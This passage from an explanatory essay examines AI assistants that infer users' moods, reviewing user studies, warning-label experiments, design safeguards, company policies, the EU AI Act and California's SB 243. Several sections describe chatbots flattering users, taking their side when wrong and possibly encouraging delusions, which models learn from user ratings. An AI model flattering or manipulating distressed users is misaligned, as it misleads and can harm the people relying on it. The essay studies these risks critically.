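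Results from an earlier version of the tool are another reason for caution. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), people designing their own chatbots misjudged 11 of 15 traits. Seeing a display of the predicted traits made them trust the chatbot more but didn't change how they revised their designs.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing what happens when people see what an AI concludes about them. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users uploaded their chat histories to a separate program, which drew inferences such as "may feel work pressure while sick" and linked each one to the messages behind it. Participants rated 215 of these inferences and were mostly comfortable with them, averaging 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. The least welcome inferences were both intrusive and surprising.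 One woman said, "Oh, my God, it knows," when the program suggested that she might be socially isolated.

Afterwards, participants reported much more interest than distress. But the researchers measured mood only once and had no comparison group, so they can't say whether the inferences changed mood. One participant did trace her distress to one inference about persevering under strain, which brought back memories of a hard time. Others said the program had taught them something about themselves. Participants judged 77% of the inferences accurate, but some may have adopted a plausible description they would never have given unprompted.

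None of these studies compared people's mood or self-image with and without the display, so they can't show whether the benefit of correcting an estimate outweighs the effect of reading it.

Some people would object to the estimate even if it were accurate. Many of the social media users whom Grill and Andalibi interviewed found accurate inferences about their emotions uncomfortable, and some saw them as a threat to their agency. The 13 people interviewed for Andalibi and Buss's *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media* mainly expected users to respond to emotion recognition by posting less, posting more vaguely or leaving the platform. People don't always do what they predict, though, and Monteiro and colleagues' volunteers had chosen to have an AI examine their chats. If users of an assistant did react this way, a dashboard would make the estimate easier to correct, but the system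 would have to base it on messages that were less honest.

### Warning users instead

A company could leave the estimate hidden and warn users about how it might affect the replies. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings with 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner identifying the chatbot as an AI. Others saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, with or without a sentence about the harm this can do. A control group saw no banner.

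The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The stronger warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people slightly less likely to say they would return, but did not reliably change how right people felt they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

The title slightly overstates how certain the results on influence are. The researchers decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 was large enough to matter, and their results for the stronger warnings are compatible with a reduction of up to about 0.2 in how right people felt they were. Even a reduction of 0.2 would be a modest benefit from a banner that stayed on screen for the whole conversation, and most real warnings are easier to ignore.

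### Letting mood change the tone only

A designer could let the woman's distress affect how the assistant speaks to her but not its opinion of what she did. One copy of the model would judge the quarrel from a neutral summary, and another would phrase the verdict kindly. The company could check this by sending the same question with and without information about her mood and comparing the verdicts, much as Li and colleagues did.

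No published study seems to have tested this two-step design on distressed users. The summary might leave out something important, or the second copy might soften the verdict so much that she misses it. Mood is also sometimes relevant to the answer. Her distress has no bearing on whether she was unfair last night, but it is a good reason not to phone her sister at midnight. The system would need to tell these two kinds of question apart, and people often ask both in one message.

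### Letting the estimate expire

Moods pass, so old estimates are often wrong. Suppose the system rates the woman's distress at 8 on Monday, and her actual distress halves each day. By Thursday it is 1, and an assistant that still acts on the 8 will console her about something she has nearly forgotten. The system could lower its estimate at the same rate or delete it after a day or two.

A time limit on estimates is hard to set because the right limit depends on the person. Upset over a quarrel may fade in a day, while grief or suicidal thinking can last for months, and deleting a warning sign could be dangerous. A company could keep signs of serious risk for longer than ordinary moods, but it would then keep the most sensitive estimates the longest.

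### Asking before storing it

Asking permission would be a change, since ChatGPT has mostly saved memories unprompted. It should also make later uses of the estimate less surprising, and surprise was associated with discomfort in Monteiro and colleagues' study. Participants were fairly comfortable with the AI company using an inference to improve conversations (3.75 out of 5), but less so with advertisers (2.58) or outside tools that act for the user (2.34).

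However, an assistant that asks "shall I remember that you've been feeling anxious?" tells the woman how she feels and makes her think about it. It could avoid this by asking once, before any particular mood comes up, whether it may remember moods. She would then be agreeing before she knows which moods it will remember, so she should be able to change her mind later.

### Using it only to detect a crisis

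The narrowest option is to ignore ordinary moods and act only on signs of danger. Even an accurate detector would be wrong about most of the conversations it flags, because crises are rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a crisis, and the detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so about one flagged conversation in twelve would involve a crisis.

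The response should therefore do little harm when the flag is wrong, which allows showing a helpline number but not sending police to someone's home. The software also has to check every conversation to find the few that matter, so users who dislike being watched would still have the same reason to hold back.

### What the companies say

OpenAI's temporary safety notes have two of these limits: they expire, and they are used only for serious concerns. Those limits don't apply to ChatGPT's general memory.

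Anthropic puts more weight on dependence. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, permits people to rely on the model for emotional support if they would endorse that reliance on reflection, and says the model should care whether they have other support. The company also runs a classifier that scans consumer chats for signs of suicide or self-harm and can trigger a banner with crisis resources. Google addressed inference more directly. When it introduced Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature the same month, it said it aimed to keep Gemini from making unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, though Gemini will discuss them if the user asks.

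Anthropic's test can fail because a person whom an assistant has made dependent may sincerely endorse the dependence. The test works best when based on what she would have thought before she became dependent. Google's rule can fail because the model must recognise which guesses are sensitive, and it may not recognise "she's annoyed with her sister" as health information.

### European law

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that the Act does not prohibit emotion recognition elsewhere. The law firm CMS cites examples from the European Commission's guidelines in which a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but the ban doesn't stop it from tracking its customers' anger.

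It is less clear whether the ban covers inference from text alone. The article refers simply to AI systems that infer emotions. A separate definition of "emotion recognition system" requires biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour, and the guidelines apply that requirement to the ban. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) explains that this puts inference from written text outside the ban. Another firm, Freshfields, says biometric data includes typing style. On this reading, an employer's assistant would be allowed to infer that a worker is angry from the words "I'm furious", but not from how she types.

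A court could disagree with the guidelines, which are not legally binding, according to a Commission official quoted in BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers*. A reasonable argument for a broader reading is that an employee has much the same interest in keeping her feelings from her employer whether software reads them from her voice or her messages. But a ban on all inference from text would be hard to follow, because language models pick up emotional tone without anyone designing them to.

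The Act also bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

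An assistant that flatters the woman into not apologising would probably fall outside both bans, because one prolonged quarrel is unlikely to count as significant harm. The case for applying a ban would be stronger if an assistant encouraged someone's delusions until she cut off her family. Even then, a regulator would have to show that the assistant's technique was "purposefully manipulative", even though the model had learned to flatter from users' ratings.

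These bans were still in place in late 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes simplification measures, approved that June, that keep the law's main provisions. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act and its new transparency rules on 2 August. One of these rules requires organisations to tell people when they are exposed to an emotion recognition system. It uses the defined term, so it clearly excludes systems that read only text. The newest ban, which the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced in December, concerns sexual images and does not affect mood tracking.

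### American state laws

Unlike the EU's emotion ban, California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, effectively requires some tracking. Companies that run companion chatbots must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or mention self-harm, including a referral to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report the number of these referrals each year. The law's definition of a companion chatbot covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, which probably includes some general assistants.

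The law also requires the company to tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that the notice will do little about flattery, although it may stop people from mistaking the chatbot for a person. A count of referrals is also a weak measure of safety. It would rise if a company sent everyone who mentioned feeling low to a helpline, and it leaves out the crises the chatbot missed.

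New York's restrictions on flattery and other companion features go further than SB 243, but they protect only under-18s.

### What remains open

The table sets these measures against the five routes by which tracking can affect a person.

| Measure | Routes it limits | Routes it leaves open or strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the estimate | Adapting, if users correct mistakes | Strengthens telling and watching |
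| Warning about flattery | None reliably | Adapting and training continue |
| Changing tone but not verdict | Part of adapting | A gentler tone can still reveal the estimate |
| Letting the estimate expire | Later telling and adapting | Effects within the conversation |
| Asking before storing | Later telling and adapting, if the user refuses | Adds asking and often telling |
| Detecting crises only | Most telling and adapting | Watching, because software checks everyone |
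| EU emotion ban | Telling and adapting based on biometric data, at work and in education | Inference from text, and most other settings |
| EU manipulation bans | Adapting and training that cause significant harm | Milder influence |
| SB 243 | None directly | Requires crisis detection |
| New York's law for minors | Part of adapting | Adults |

The influence of users' moods is hardest to keep out of training. A company could delete every stored mood estimate, let mood affect the system's tone but not its verdicts, and still train its next model on thumbs-ups from people who were upset when they gave them. To leave those ratings out, it would first have to estimate who was upset.
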